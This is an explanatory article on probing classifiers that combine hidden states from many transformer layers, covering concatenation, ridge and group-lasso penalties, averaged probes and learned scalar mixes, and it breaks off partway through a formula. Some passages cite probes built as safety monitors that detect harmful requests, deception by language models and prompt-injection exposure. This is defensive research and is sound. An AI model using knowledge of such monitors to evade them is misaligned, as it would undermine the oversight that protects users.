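# Combining hidden states from many layers in probing classifiers

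## Hidden states, layers and probes

A probing classifier, or probe, is a small model trained to predict some property of an input from the internal states of a larger neural network, whose weights stay fixed. The property might be a word's part of speech, the truth of a statement or the harmfulness of a request. Most probes use one layer of the network, but multi-layer probes combine several by joining the layers' vectors end to end, averaging them with learned weights, or adding one layer at a time while the researcher tracks the score. Researchers use multi-layer probes to improve predictions and to find where a network represents a property, and these two purposes require different evidence.

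In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) traces probing to two 2015 studies that trained classifiers on static word embeddings, which give each word the same vector in every sentence. The name came a year later from work on image recognition. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) fitted a linear classifier to every layer of a network and called these classifiers "probes".

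### From tokens to hidden states

Most work on probes now concerns transformers, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each token in a table. This vector, the token embedding, is the token's hidden state at layer 0. It depends on the token, and in some models on its position, but not on the surrounding words. The "bank" of a river and the "bank" that lends money therefore have the same entry in the table.

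The vectors then pass through a series of blocks. Each block has an attention module, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately. After every block, each token has a new vector of the same length, called its hidden state at that layer. A model with L blocks produces L + 1 hidden states per token, one for the embedding and one for each block. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, which covers a widely used software library, uses the same count. BERT-large, a 24-block language model from Google that much of the probing literature studies, turns a sentence of 13 tokens into 13 × 25 = 325 hidden states of 1,024 numbers each.

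A block does not replace the vector it receives. It adds to it. If $h_\ell$ stands for the hidden states of all tokens after block $\ell$, then Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the two steps as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Following the recursion back to the start gives

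$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\right).$$

The hidden state at layer $\ell$ is the token embedding plus everything that blocks 1 to $\ell$ have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. The equations leave out layer normalisation, which rescales the vectors. BERT normalises after each addition, so its hidden state is this sum with a rescaling at every step.

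*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that whatever one layer adds to the residual stream stays there until a later layer removes it. The paper reports hints that some neurons and attention heads remove information by reading it and writing out its negative, which frees room for something else. Still, neighbouring hidden states differ by the output of a single block and share much of their content. A probe that can read a property at layer 10 can usually read it at layer 11 too, and this overlap causes much of the difficulty in interpreting probes that read both layers.

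### What a probe measures

To build a probe, a researcher runs labelled examples through the model, stores the hidden states and fits a classifier to them. The plainest kind is linear,

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_\ell + b),$$

where $h_\ell$ is now the hidden state of one token, softmax turns raw scores into probabilities, and training changes only $W$ and $b$. Some researchers use a small MLP in place of the linear map, to catch properties that the hidden state encodes in a more tangled form. Either way, a classifier that takes its input from one layer is a single-layer probe.

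The model is frozen, so its weights do not change while the probe is trained. Alain and Bengio compared their probes to thermometers, which should measure a temperature without changing it. If training also updated the model, the model would adapt to the task, and a good score would partly reflect the new training. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, froze BERT so that training could not rearrange its representations to suit the probe.

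Besides accuracy, probes are often evaluated with F1 and AUROC. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the probe's positive predictions that are correct) and recall (the share of actual positives that the probe finds). AUROC is the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

A high score on fresh examples shows that a classifier of this kind can extract the property from the hidden state. The score depends on how easily the classifier can read the information as well as on whether the information is there. Processing cannot add information about the input, so a deeper layer taken as a whole never holds more of it than an earlier one, but it can hold the information in a form that a linear classifier can use more easily. When Alain and Bengio probed ResNet-50, an image-recognition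 network, for the correct image class, the probe's error fell almost steadily with depth, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last layer they probed. In a transformer, however, a single token's hidden state can gain information with depth, because attention brings in material from the rest of the text.

A high score also does not show that the model learned the property in training. In a small, untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio saw probe error drop from 8% to 2% on random features alone. A flexible probe can also learn much of the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label, which a probe can get right only by memorising. They used hidden states from ELMo, a language model that predates BERT and builds on recurrent networks. A linear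 probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real part-of-speech tags and 71.2% on the random labels, while an MLP probe reached 97.3% and 92.8%. The gap between the two figures, which they call selectivity, was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the MLP, so the MLP's part-of-speech score is much weaker evidence about ELMo even though it is slightly higher.

Low scores are also ambiguous. Liu, Gardner and colleagues (2019) observe in *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations* that the hidden state may lack the information, or the probe may lack the capacity to extract it. When they used ELMo's hidden states to detect grammatical errors, a linear probe scored 29.4 out of 100 and an MLP probe scored 47.5, so the linear probe alone would have led them to underestimate what ELMo encodes.

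A probe's score, high or low, doesn't show whether the model itself uses the property. Barez and colleagues note that the hidden state may contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation uses.

### Edge probing

Much of the evidence on multi-layer probes comes from a single test format, edge probing. *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) introduced it to put a range of linguistic tasks into the same format. The probe receives only the vectors of the tokens inside one or two marked stretches of a sentence, called spans, and must label the span or the relation between the two. Any information about the rest of the sentence must therefore already be in the vectors the model produced for those tokens.

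The table lists six tasks and illustrates five of them with the sentence "The important thing about Disney is that it is a global brand." The sixth, dependency labelling, uses a different corpus, and its example is "Atmosphere is always fun".

| Task | What the probe must decide | Span or spans | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | The word's grammatical class | "brand" | Noun |
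| Constituent labelling | The type of phrase | "is a global brand" | Verb phrase |
| Dependency labelling | How one word relates grammatically to another | "Atmosphere"; "fun" | Nominal subject |
| Entity labelling | The kind of thing named | "Disney" | Organization |
| Semantic role labelling | The part a phrase plays in what the verb describes | "is"; "The important thing about Disney" | Arg1, from a fixed list of roles |
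| Coreference | Whether two expressions refer to the same thing | "Disney"; "it" | True |

The other two of the eight tasks are semantic proto-role labelling and relation classification. The first involves identifying finer attributes of a participant, such as whether it is aware of what is happening. The second involves identifying real-world relations, such as cause and effect.

The probe uses a learned weighted average to condense each span into one vector. A two-layer MLP then takes the span vectors and makes a yes-or-no decision on every possible label, and F1 summarises those decisions. The probe is given the correct spans, so its scores are not comparable with those of systems that must find the spans themselves. The scores also need a baseline, since many labels can be predicted from the word alone. On one set of annotated sentences, Tenney and colleagues found that a probe on BERT's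 layer 0, where the vectors don't yet contain any context, got 89% of part-of-speech tags right.

### Why read more than one layer

Suppose a label depends on both a word's identity and its role in the sentence. Identity may be easiest to read near layer 0 and role near layer 15, in which case a probe confined to either layer gets only half of the information it needs. In their work on BERT, Tenney and colleagues argued against relying on a single-layer probe because the information about a span may be spread over several layers. They added that the model may discard information in its higher layers.

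Probe scores often fall in the upper layers. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) fitted a separate linear probe to each of 18 layers in seven models, and accuracy typically peaked in the middle layers and then declined.

Despite the decline, later layers may still contain the information but mix it with other signals so that a linear probe can no longer separate it. In that case, the information is easier to separate in an earlier layer.

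Some results are consistent with information being spread across layers. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), a probe on all 81 hidden states of Llama-3.3-70B predicted whether the model needed an external tool with an AUROC of 0.936, compared with 0.912 for a probe on the middle layer alone. But a probe with 81 times as many inputs can also overfit its training data more easily. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), an MLP probe on all layers did worse than one on a single layer, with an AUROC of 0.847 compared with 0.925 on one dataset of harmful content.

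The other reason to read several layers is that nobody knows beforehand which one is best. Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between the Layers*, compared layers across 25 models and 13 datasets. In 383 comparisons on encoders, the family of models that includes BERT, the final layer was best only 23.5% of the time, and choosing the best layer with hindsight would have gained 3.0 percentage points over the final layer. The best layer also depended on how the researchers combined the token vectors into one vector per text. When they averaged over all tokens, 61.1% of runs peaked early in the model, whereas 66.8% peaked late when they read only a special summary token. *Truth as a Trajectory* (2026) similarly reports that, for linear probes on middle and late layers, no single layer was best on every dataset.

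A middle layer is a sensible default for a probe, because Liu and colleagues found that the middle layers of transformers transfer best to new tasks, but it is still a guess for any particular property. The alternative is to train a probe on every layer and keep the best one. This requires labelled data and, for Llama-3.3-70B, 81 training runs. The chosen probe also needs a fresh test set, because the best of 81 scores is partly luck. A multi-layer probe learns which layers to use during training.

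### Predicting a property and locating it

Whether it is worth combining layers depends on what the probe is for. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) studies probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and its findings informed probes that Google now runs on its Gemini models. The probes in the paper read one fixed layer from the middle of the network. They had to detect these requests without flagging ordinary programming questions, and to use far less compute than a second language model would. For that purpose, reading ten layers would be justified if it reduced errors without using too much compute, regardless of which of the ten carried the signal.

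Other researchers want to know where the model represents a property. Tenney and colleagues, for example, found that part-of-speech information appears at lower layers of BERT than coreference information. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to keep the model frozen, train the same kind of probe at many places and rank the places by how well each probe does. Barez and colleagues accept using probes to compare layers, as long as nobody takes the comparisons as proof that the model relies on the property.

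A probe's accuracy does not show which layers contain a property. If layers 10 and 11 both contain it, a probe can predict it equally well from either one or from any blend of the two. This ambiguity is harmless to someone building a detector.

Even with single-layer probes, the layer that does best can depend on the measure. Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo's first two layers on part-of-speech tagging. The first had higher accuracy (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 points against 26.0). They explain that word identity may be easier to read from the first layer, so a probe there can gain more accuracy by memorising which words take which tags.

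## Concatenating layers

The most direct way to give a probe several layers is concatenation, which joins a token's hidden states end to end into one long vector. For a model with $L$ blocks and hidden states of $d$ numbers each, the vector is

$$z = [h_0; h_1; \dots; h_L] \in \mathbb{R}^{(L+1)d}.$$

A linear probe with a yes-or-no output turns this vector into one score,

$$s = w^\top z + b = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} w_\ell^\top h_\ell + b,$$

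where $w_\ell$ is the stretch of $w$ that lines up with layer $\ell$. Each layer therefore has its own weight vector. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a probe of this form that reads every layer of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to detect harmful exchanges.

With a separate weight vector for each layer, the probe can add or subtract hidden states along a direction. If the weight vectors for layers 3 and 20 are equal, the probe adds the two hidden states' components along that direction. If they are opposite, it measures how far the hidden state moved along that direction between the two layers. For neighbouring layers, the difference $h_\ell - h_{\ell-1}$ is exactly what block $\ell$ added to the residual stream (only approximately in BERT, because of its normalisation), so the probe can read the output of a single block, while a single-layer probe has access only to the running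 total.

A single-layer probe is a special case of a concatenated one, with every other layer's weights set to zero. The best concatenated probe therefore fits the training data at least as well as the best single-layer probe, though it may do worse on new data.

### Recovering a label by subtraction

Suppose each hidden state is a single number. Layer 1 holds noise $n$, and the next block adds the label $y$, so layer 2 holds $n + y$. Let $y$ be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let $n$ follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 3, independently of $y$.

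A probe on layer 1 can only guess. A probe on layer 2 does best by predicting the sign of $n + y$, which is right 63% of the time because the noise usually swamps the label. A concatenated probe with weights −1 and +1 computes

$$(-1)\cdot n + (+1)\cdot(n + y) = y$$

and is right every time.

Layer 1 holds no information about $y$ on its own, but it gets as large a weight as layer 2 because the probe uses it to remove the noise in layer 2. A researcher who scored each layer separately and dropped the worst one would lose the layer that makes exact recovery possible. A scalar mix can't subtract one layer from the other because its weights are all positive.

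A linear probe on concatenated layers cannot learn some relationships between the layers. Suppose two layers each hold +1 or −1 and the label is whether they match. No cutoff on a weighted sum of the two numbers separates the matching pairs from the mismatched ones, because the sums for (+1, +1) and (−1, −1) are opposites, as are the sums for (+1, −1) and (−1, +1). An MLP on the same concatenated vector can learn the distinction.

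### The cost of 81 layers

Llama-3.3-70B, a language model from Meta, has 81 hidden states of 8,192 numbers each. A binary linear probe on all of them has 81 × 8,192 = 663,552 weights, compared with 8,192 for one layer. The count grows with the number of labels, so a linear probe that chooses among 50 labels has about 33 million weights. An MLP probe with 256 hidden units has about 170 million in its first layer.

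The linear probe still takes little compute to run. *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives a figure of two operations per weight for each token, which comes to about 1.3 million for Llama-3.3-70B. By the same rule of thumb, the model itself uses about 140 billion operations per token. Storing the training data is more of a burden. At 16 bits per number, the hidden states from all layers for 100,000 tokens take up 133 gigabytes, compared with 1.6 gigabytes for a single layer.

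The larger problem is overfitting. With 20,000 labelled examples, a linear probe on the concatenated vectors can fit any assignment of labels, even a random one, as long as the vectors are linearly independent, which is easily possible in 663,552 dimensions. A linear probe on one layer, with 8,192 dimensions, almost certainly can't fit a random assignment of 20,000 labels perfectly. A perfect training score from the concatenated probe is therefore no evidence that it has found the property.

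Concatenating neighbouring layers adds another way to overfit because the layers overlap. If layers 10 and 11 are nearly identical, weights of +1,000 and −1,000 magnify the small difference between them. In the subtraction example that difference was the label, but in real data it may match the training labels only by chance. Concatenating even a few layers can hurt performance. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026), joining three adjacent layers lowered a linear probe's mean AUROC from 0.964 to 0.956.

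### Ridge penalties

The usual defence is to make large weights costly. A ridge penalty adds the sum of the squared weights to the quantity that training minimises:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{loss}(y_i, s_i) + \lambda \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \lVert w_\ell \rVert_2^2.$$

Here $N$ is the number of examples, $\lVert w_\ell \rVert_2$ is the length of layer $\ell$'s weight vector, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Weights of +1,000 and −1,000 add two million times $\lambda$ to the total, so the fitted probe keeps them only if they reduce the prediction error by more than that.

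Before fitting, the researcher puts the inputs on a common scale. Otherwise a layer with large values could influence the score through small weights and largely escape the penalty. The researcher then fits the probe at several values of $\lambda$, keeps the version that scores best on validation data, and tests it on fresh examples. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses standardised hidden states and a ridge-type penalty in this way, and *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal* (2026) picks the penalty strength that gives the best agreement with human labels on validation data. Both fit one layer at a time, but the procedure is the same for a concatenated vector.

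Hidden states from the same text resemble each other, so *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* never tests a probe on a reasoning chain that also supplied its training data. If the training and validation sets shared a text, a probe could score well by memorising it, and the researcher would choose too weak a regularisation penalty.

The subtraction example shows what ridge gives up. With squared error as the loss, the best weights satisfy

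$$w_1 = -\frac{9}{9+\lambda}\,w_2,$$

where 9 is the variance of the noise. Without a penalty the weights are equal and opposite, and the noise cancels. At $\lambda = 1$ they shrink to about −0.31 and +0.34. The score is then proportional to $y + 0.1n$, and the probe is still right more than 99.9% of the time. At $\lambda = 9$ the score is proportional to $y + 0.5n$ and accuracy drops to 75%. A strong enough penalty destroys the cancellation that made concatenation worthwhile, which is why the choice of $\lambda$ needs validation data.

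### Group-lasso penalties

Ridge shrinks weights but almost never makes them exactly zero, so the finished probe still needs all 81 layers. A group lasso can remove layers altogether. It treats each layer's weights as a group and penalises the length of the weight vector without squaring it:

$$\lambda \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \lVert w_\ell \rVert_2.$$

*Stability Selection for Structured Variable Selection* (2017) notes that the weights of a group are therefore either all zero or all non-zero in the solution. This happens because the penalty uses the group's length, which has the same slope all the way to zero. Ridge uses the squared length, which flattens out near zero, so it pushes a weight vector toward zero less and less as the vector shrinks. A group's length is zero only when every weight in it is zero, as *Feature Selection for High-Dimensional Neural Network Potentials with the Adaptive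 Group Lasso* (2023) notes.

A standard training algorithm repeats two steps. It first changes all the weights a little to reduce the prediction error, as in ordinary training. It then shortens each layer's weight vector by a fixed amount $\tau$, the step size times $\lambda$, and sets the whole vector to zero if it was shorter than that:

$$w_\ell \leftarrow \max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\tau}{\lVert w_\ell \rVert_2}\right) w_\ell.$$

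A weight vector that is already zero stays at zero. With $\tau = 0.1$, a weight vector of length 2 shrinks to 1.9, while one of length 0.05 is set to zero. The probe uses that layer again only if a later error-reducing step gives it a weight vector longer than 0.1.

Because the algorithm fits all layers together, it can keep layer 1 in the subtraction example if $\lambda$ is small enough. It selects layers based on what each adds to the others, rather than what a probe could decode from each layer alone.

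### Shrinking the input

Another option is to give the probe less to read in the first place. The table shows the savings for Llama-3.3-70B.

| Layers in the concatenation | Weights in a binary linear probe | Storage for 100,000 tokens |
|---|---:|---:|
| All 81 | 663,552 | 133 GB |
| Every second layer (41) | 335,872 | 67 GB |
| Six | 49,152 | 9.8 GB |
| Three | 24,576 | 4.9 GB |
| One | 8,192 | 1.6 GB |

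*LYNX* (Akgül, Kalaycı et al., 2025) concatenates hidden states from two layers in the middle of the model and the last layer. Its probe decides when a reasoning model can stop thinking and answer. At words such as "hmm" and "wait", the probe estimates whether the answer would be correct if the model stopped there. The probe is a two-layer MLP, so it can learn combinations of layers that a weighted sum can't express.

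A more mechanical rule is to skip every other layer. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues, 2026) does this because hidden states often change little from one layer to the next. It also leaves out the early layers, using layers 9, 11, 13 and so on up to 31 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, twelve in all. It does not concatenate the hidden states, but its reason for skipping layers also applies to concatenation. If a concatenated probe skips layer 11, it can still compute from layers 10 and 12 what blocks 11 and 12 added together, but it can no longer separate their contributions.

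Instead of choosing layers, a researcher can choose individual numbers within them. Evci, Dumoulin and colleagues (2022), in *Head2Toe*, did this for image-recognition networks. With ResNet-50, concatenation could produce 1.7 million numbers, or features, per image, while each of their 19 tasks had only 1,000 training examples. Their method has four steps:

1. Average neighbouring values within each layer to reduce their number, scale each layer's vector to length 1, and concatenate the results.
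2. Train a linear classifier with a group-lasso penalty in which each group holds the weights from one feature to all the classes.
3. Rank the features by the length of their weight vectors and keep the top fraction, with cross-validation to decide how many.
4. Train a new linear classifier on those features alone, without a penalty.

The scaling in step 1 makes the ranking in step 3 meaningful, because a feature with large values needs only small weights. The method often kept a few thousand features out of more than a million. On ResNet-50 its mean accuracy was 65.8%, compared with 64.3% for a group-lasso classifier on all the features and 63.3% for ridge. On a vision transformer the three figures were closer together, at 63.3%, 62.7% and 61.8% in the same order.

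Evci and colleagues also tried selecting whole layers instead of individual features. For the same number of features, this did worse on average, which suggests that the useful features were scattered over many layers. Features selected for one task usually gave lower accuracy on another.

Compression that ignores the labels is riskier. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps only the few directions along which the inputs vary most. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses it to reduce each layer's 2,048 numbers to 16 before fitting a single-layer probe. In the subtraction example, the direction of greatest variation in the two concatenated numbers accounts for 97% of their variance and is mostly noise. A probe using only this direction would be right 57% of the time, because PCA discards the small difference that holds the label.

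A projection trained on the labels can avoid this loss. In *Vertical Fusion* (2026), an MLP compresses the concatenated layers of an image model into one short vector. *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (2026) describes a method that selects layers, shrinks each to 256 numbers with its own small adapter, and concatenates the results. The final classifier has fewer inputs in both cases, but the projection's own weights can also overfit.

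### Averaging separate probes

Instead of concatenating the hidden states, a researcher can fit a separate probe to each layer and combine the probes' scores. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, did this with probes that detect deception by language models. They chose six layers, spread from 30% to 90% of the model's depth, and fitted a linear probe to each. They then converted each probe's score to a probability and averaged the six probabilities.

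Averaging the raw scores of $K$ such probes would give

$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{\ell}\left(w_\ell^\top h_\ell + b_\ell\right),$$

which has the same form as a linear probe on the concatenated layers and almost the same number of weights. For a model with hidden states of 4,096 numbers, the six separate probes have 24,582 parameters and a concatenated linear probe has 24,577. The difference lies in the training. Separate fitting chooses each $w_\ell$ as if the other layers did not exist, so no probe learns to cancel another layer's noise. In the subtraction example, the probe on layer 1 gives every input a probability of one half, and adding it to the average leaves accuracy at layer 2's 63%.

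Hollinsworth and colleagues also drop any layer whose probe has a training loss of 0.6 or more, where constant guessing gives about 0.69. All six of their layers passed, but the rule would remove layer 1 from the example. A concatenated probe can exploit accidental differences between neighbouring layers by giving them huge opposite weights, and fitting each layer's probe separately prevents this. Separate fitting also lets a researcher add a layer without retraining the other probes.

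Another probe by Hollinsworth and colleagues concatenates the same six layers and projects them to 64 numbers per token. It then computes how these numbers vary together across the tokens of a passage, so it can detect that a feature in one layer rises with a feature in another. Averaged scores cannot capture this relation. At the same model size, the probe has 3.2 million parameters, about 130 times as many as the six linear probes. Hollinsworth and colleagues had about 153,000 transcripts to train it on.

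Chrabąszcz and colleagues replace the plain average with a learned, possibly negative weight for each layer's score. Even negative weights cannot subtract $n$ if the researcher fits the layer probes first, because the layer 1 probe in the example has already discarded it. Training the probes and the combining weights together makes subtraction possible, because the error in the final prediction can then adjust the layer 1 probe to pass $n$ on.

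## Learned scalar mixes

Concatenation gives each layer its own weight vector, or its own matrix when there are several labels. A scalar mix gives each layer a single number. Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018), in *Deep contextualized word representations*, introduced the method together with ELMo, which has three layers of hidden states, so that other language systems could draw on all three. In the notation used so far, the mixed vector for one token is

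$$h_{\mathrm{mix}} = \gamma \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\ell h_\ell, \qquad s_\ell = \frac{e^{a_\ell}}{\sum_{k=0}^{L} e^{a_k}}.$$

Training adjusts the numbers $a_0, \dots, a_L$ and the overall scale $\gamma$. The second formula is the softmax, so the mixing weights sum to 1 and each is positive, though it can be very small. For three layers, $a = (0, 1, 0)$ gives mixing weights of 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21. Only the differences between the $a_\ell$ matter, since adding the same number to all of them leaves the weights unchanged.

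The mixed vector is as long as a single hidden state. In their first edge-probing experiments, Tenney and colleagues used mixed vectors of 768 numbers for the smaller BERT model, whereas concatenating just its embeddings and top layer produced vectors of 1,536. On Llama-3.3-70B, which has 81 hidden states, a scalar mix adds 82 parameters to a single-layer probe. Tenney and colleagues chose the scalar mix for their later work on BERT because it lets a probe use many layers without adding many parameters. The formula works for any network whose layers have the same width. *Dissecting Contextual Word Embeddings* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) applied it to recurrent, convolutional and transformer models with 2 to 16 layers.

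### Training the weights

Peters and colleagues froze the language model and trained the mixing weights together with the system that used the mixed vector. Each task therefore got its own weights, and nobody had to score the layers beforehand. In a probe, the weights are trained the same way, with the classifier in place of the larger system.

The gradient shows how a layer gains weight. Let $m = \sum_k s_k h_k$ be the weighted average before scaling, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $h_{\mathrm{mix}}$. For one token,

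$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{loss}}{\partial a_\ell} = \gamma\, s_\ell \; g^\top (h_\ell - m).$$

Training moves against this gradient, so when $\gamma$ is positive, $a_\ell$ rises if shifting the average toward layer $\ell$'s hidden state would improve the prediction. That depends on the classifier's current weights, which determine $g$. Meanwhile, the classifier adapts to the layers that already have weight in the mix. Because the gradient includes the factor $s_\ell$, a layer with a very small mixing weight recovers slowly under plain gradient descent.

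The scale $\gamma$ doesn't let a linear probe express anything new, since the probe could multiply its own weights by the same factor, but it does make training easier. Peters and colleagues explain that ELMo's hidden states and the task system's own vectors have different distributions, which $\gamma$ can correct for. The scale mattered most when they used only ELMo's top layer. Without it, a system for judging whether one sentence follows from another performed well below the same system without ELMo, and training for semantic role labelling failed completely.

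A single scale can't correct for differences between the layers. If the values in one layer are ten times as large as those in another, the first contributes ten times as much to an equal mix. Before mixing, Peters and colleagues therefore sometimes applied layer normalisation, which shifts and rescales each hidden state to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It was part of their best configuration for the sentence-inference task but not for question answering or coreference.

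They also sometimes added a penalty on the layer weights to the loss,

$$\lambda \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} a_\ell^2.$$

Penalising the squares of the $a_\ell$ resembles the ridge penalty on a concatenated probe, but ridge pulls each layer's contribution toward zero, while a strong penalty here turns the mix into a plain average, because the softmax weights $s_\ell$ are equal when every $a_\ell$ is zero. Penalising the squares of the $s_\ell$ instead would favour the same average, because numbers that sum to 1 have the smallest sum of squares when they are equal.

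Peters and colleagues found that a penalty of $\lambda = 1$ effectively produced a plain average, while $\lambda = 0.001$ let the weights vary. They used no penalty for question answering and coreference, and $\lambda = 0.001$ for sentence inference and sentiment. For named entities, where the training set was small, they got the best results with $\lambda = 0.1$, which kept the weights practically constant.

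### A mix is a constrained concatenation

Let a linear probe with matrix $W$ read the mixed vector, and absorb $\gamma$ into $W$. With $z$ again standing for the concatenated hidden states, the probe's raw scores for the labels are

$$W\sum_{\ell=0}^{L} s_\ell h_\ell + b \;=\; \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} (s_\ell W)\, h_\ell + b \;=\; [\,s_0W,\; s_1W,\; \dots,\; s_LW\,]\, z + b.$$

The last expression is a linear probe on the concatenated layers, with matrix $s_\ell W$ for layer $\ell$. A scalar mix followed by a linear probe is therefore a special case of a concatenated probe.

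A concatenated probe can be rewritten as a linear probe on a scalar mix exactly when its layer matrices are positive multiples of one another. To rewrite such a probe, let its matrices be $c_\ell V$, where $V$ is shared across layers and each $c_\ell$ is positive, and let $C$ be the sum of the $c_\ell$. Setting $s_\ell = c_\ell / C$ and $W = CV$ gives a scalar mix that makes the same predictions.

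Each row of $W$ is the direction the probe uses for one label. A scalar mix uses the same directions in every layer and can't reverse them in some layers but not others. It is equivalent to applying the same probe to every layer and averaging the outputs with weights $s_\ell$. With 50 labels on Llama-3.3-70B, a scalar mix needs about 410,000 weights, compared with 33 million for concatenation.

A transformer's layers share a residual stream, so it is reasonable to assume that they encode a property along the same direction. The assumption fails if the model encodes the property along direction $u$ in layer 3 and along a different direction $v$ in layer 20. To use both layers, a probe on the scalar mix has to read a combined direction such as $u + v$, so it also picks up whatever lies along $v$ in layer 3 and along $u$ in layer 20. A probe on the concatenated hidden states can read $u$ in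 layer 3 and $v$ in layer 20 separately.

An MLP probe has the same constraint as a linear probe. Its first step is a linear map of the mixed vector, so the same equation holds for that step, and later steps can't recover any information lost in the averaging.

### When averaging helps and when it cancels

Suppose again that each hidden state is a single number and the label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Layer 1 holds $y + e_1$ and layer 2 holds $y + e_2$, where the two noise terms are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A probe on either layer alone is right 84% of the time. Mixing the layers equally averages out some of the noise, so a probe on the mix is right 92% of the time, which is the best any concatenated probe can do.

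Now let the feature flip sign, so that layer 2 holds $-y + e_2$. A mix with weight $s$ on layer 1 gives

$$s(y + e_1) + (1-s)(-y + e_2) = (2s-1)\,y + s\,e_1 + (1-s)\,e_2.$$

At $s = 1/2$ the label cancels out, so no classifier trained on the mix can beat chance, even though each layer alone gives 84% accuracy. A probe on the concatenated layers subtracts layer 2 from layer 1, which gives $2y + e_1 - e_2$ and again 92% accuracy.

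A learned mix can avoid the cancellation by moving away from equal weights. The best it can do is put nearly all the weight on one layer, which brings it back to 84% but makes almost no use of the other layer. If training starts from equal weights, the mix shifts towards layer 1 when the classifier's random starting weight is positive and towards layer 2 when it is negative. A strong ELMo penalty hurts here because it keeps the mix close to equal weights, where the label signal cancels.

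In the earlier example, where layer 1 held noise $n$ and layer 2 held $n + y$, the mix is

$$s\,n + (1-s)(n+y) = n + (1-s)\,y.$$

No choice of $s$ removes any of the noise, so the mix can at best match layer 2's accuracy of 63%. Equal weights reduce accuracy to 57%.

### Loosening the constraint

The simplest change is to drop the softmax and let the weights take any value:

$$h_{\mathrm{mix}} = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} c_\ell h_\ell, \qquad c_\ell \in \mathbb{R}.$$

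Weights of −1 and +1 now recover $y$ exactly in the noise example, and weights of +1 and −1 give the full 92% in the sign-flip example. But because each layer has only one weight, the mix subtracts whole vectors. If a second property has the same sign in both layers, the subtraction that helps with the first property erases the second. A concatenated probe avoids this because it can subtract along one direction and add along another.

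*Depth-Wise Attention (DWAtt)* (ElNokrashy, AlKhamissi and Diab, 2022) compares methods that give each layer a single number, a vector or a full matrix. With a vector $v_\ell$ per layer, the mix multiplies each layer's hidden state elementwise by $v_\ell$ and sums the results. For a linear probe with a binary output, this is as flexible as concatenation, because the products of the probe's weights and $v_\ell$ can form any weight vector for layer $\ell$. With several labels, the mix is less flexible than concatenation because all labels share the same $v_\ell$.

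The table shows the matrix each method applies to layer $\ell$. The last column shows the number of weights, excluding the bias, in a yes-or-no probe on Llama-3.3-70B.

| Method | Matrix for layer $\ell$ | Weights |
|---|---|---:|
| Scalar mix | $s_\ell W$, with $s_\ell > 0$ | 8,274 |
| Unconstrained weights | $c_\ell W$, with $c_\ell$ of either sign | 8,273 |
| One vector per layer | $W\,\mathrm{diag}(v_\ell)$ | 671,744 |
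| Concatenation | $W_\ell$ | 663,552 |

### Sparse weights

A softmax mix gives every layer some weight, so the finished probe still needs all of them. Sparsemax is an alternative that can set weights to exactly zero. *Sparse Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (2019) defines it as the point closest to $a$ among all lists of non-negative weights that sum to 1:

$$\mathrm{sparsemax}(a) = \arg\min_{p \in \triangle} \lVert p - a \rVert^2,$$

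where $\triangle$ is the set of all such lists. The solution subtracts one threshold $t$ from every $a_\ell$ and replaces negative results with zero, with $t$ chosen to make the total 1. For $a = (1, 0.8, -0.5)$ the threshold is 0.4 and the weights are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Softmax would give 0.49, 0.40 and 0.11.

Rei, Treviso and colleagues (2022), in *CometKiwi*, used sparsemax in place of softmax in the ELMo formula. Their system estimates the quality of machine translations, and they wanted it to ignore layers that don't help. They also tried a finer mix with a second set of weights for the attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention module. If $h_{\ell,j}$ is the output of head $j$ in layer $\ell$, the formula becomes

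$$h_{\mathrm{mix}} = \gamma \sum_{\ell} s_\ell \sum_{j} r_{\ell,j}\, h_{\ell,j},$$

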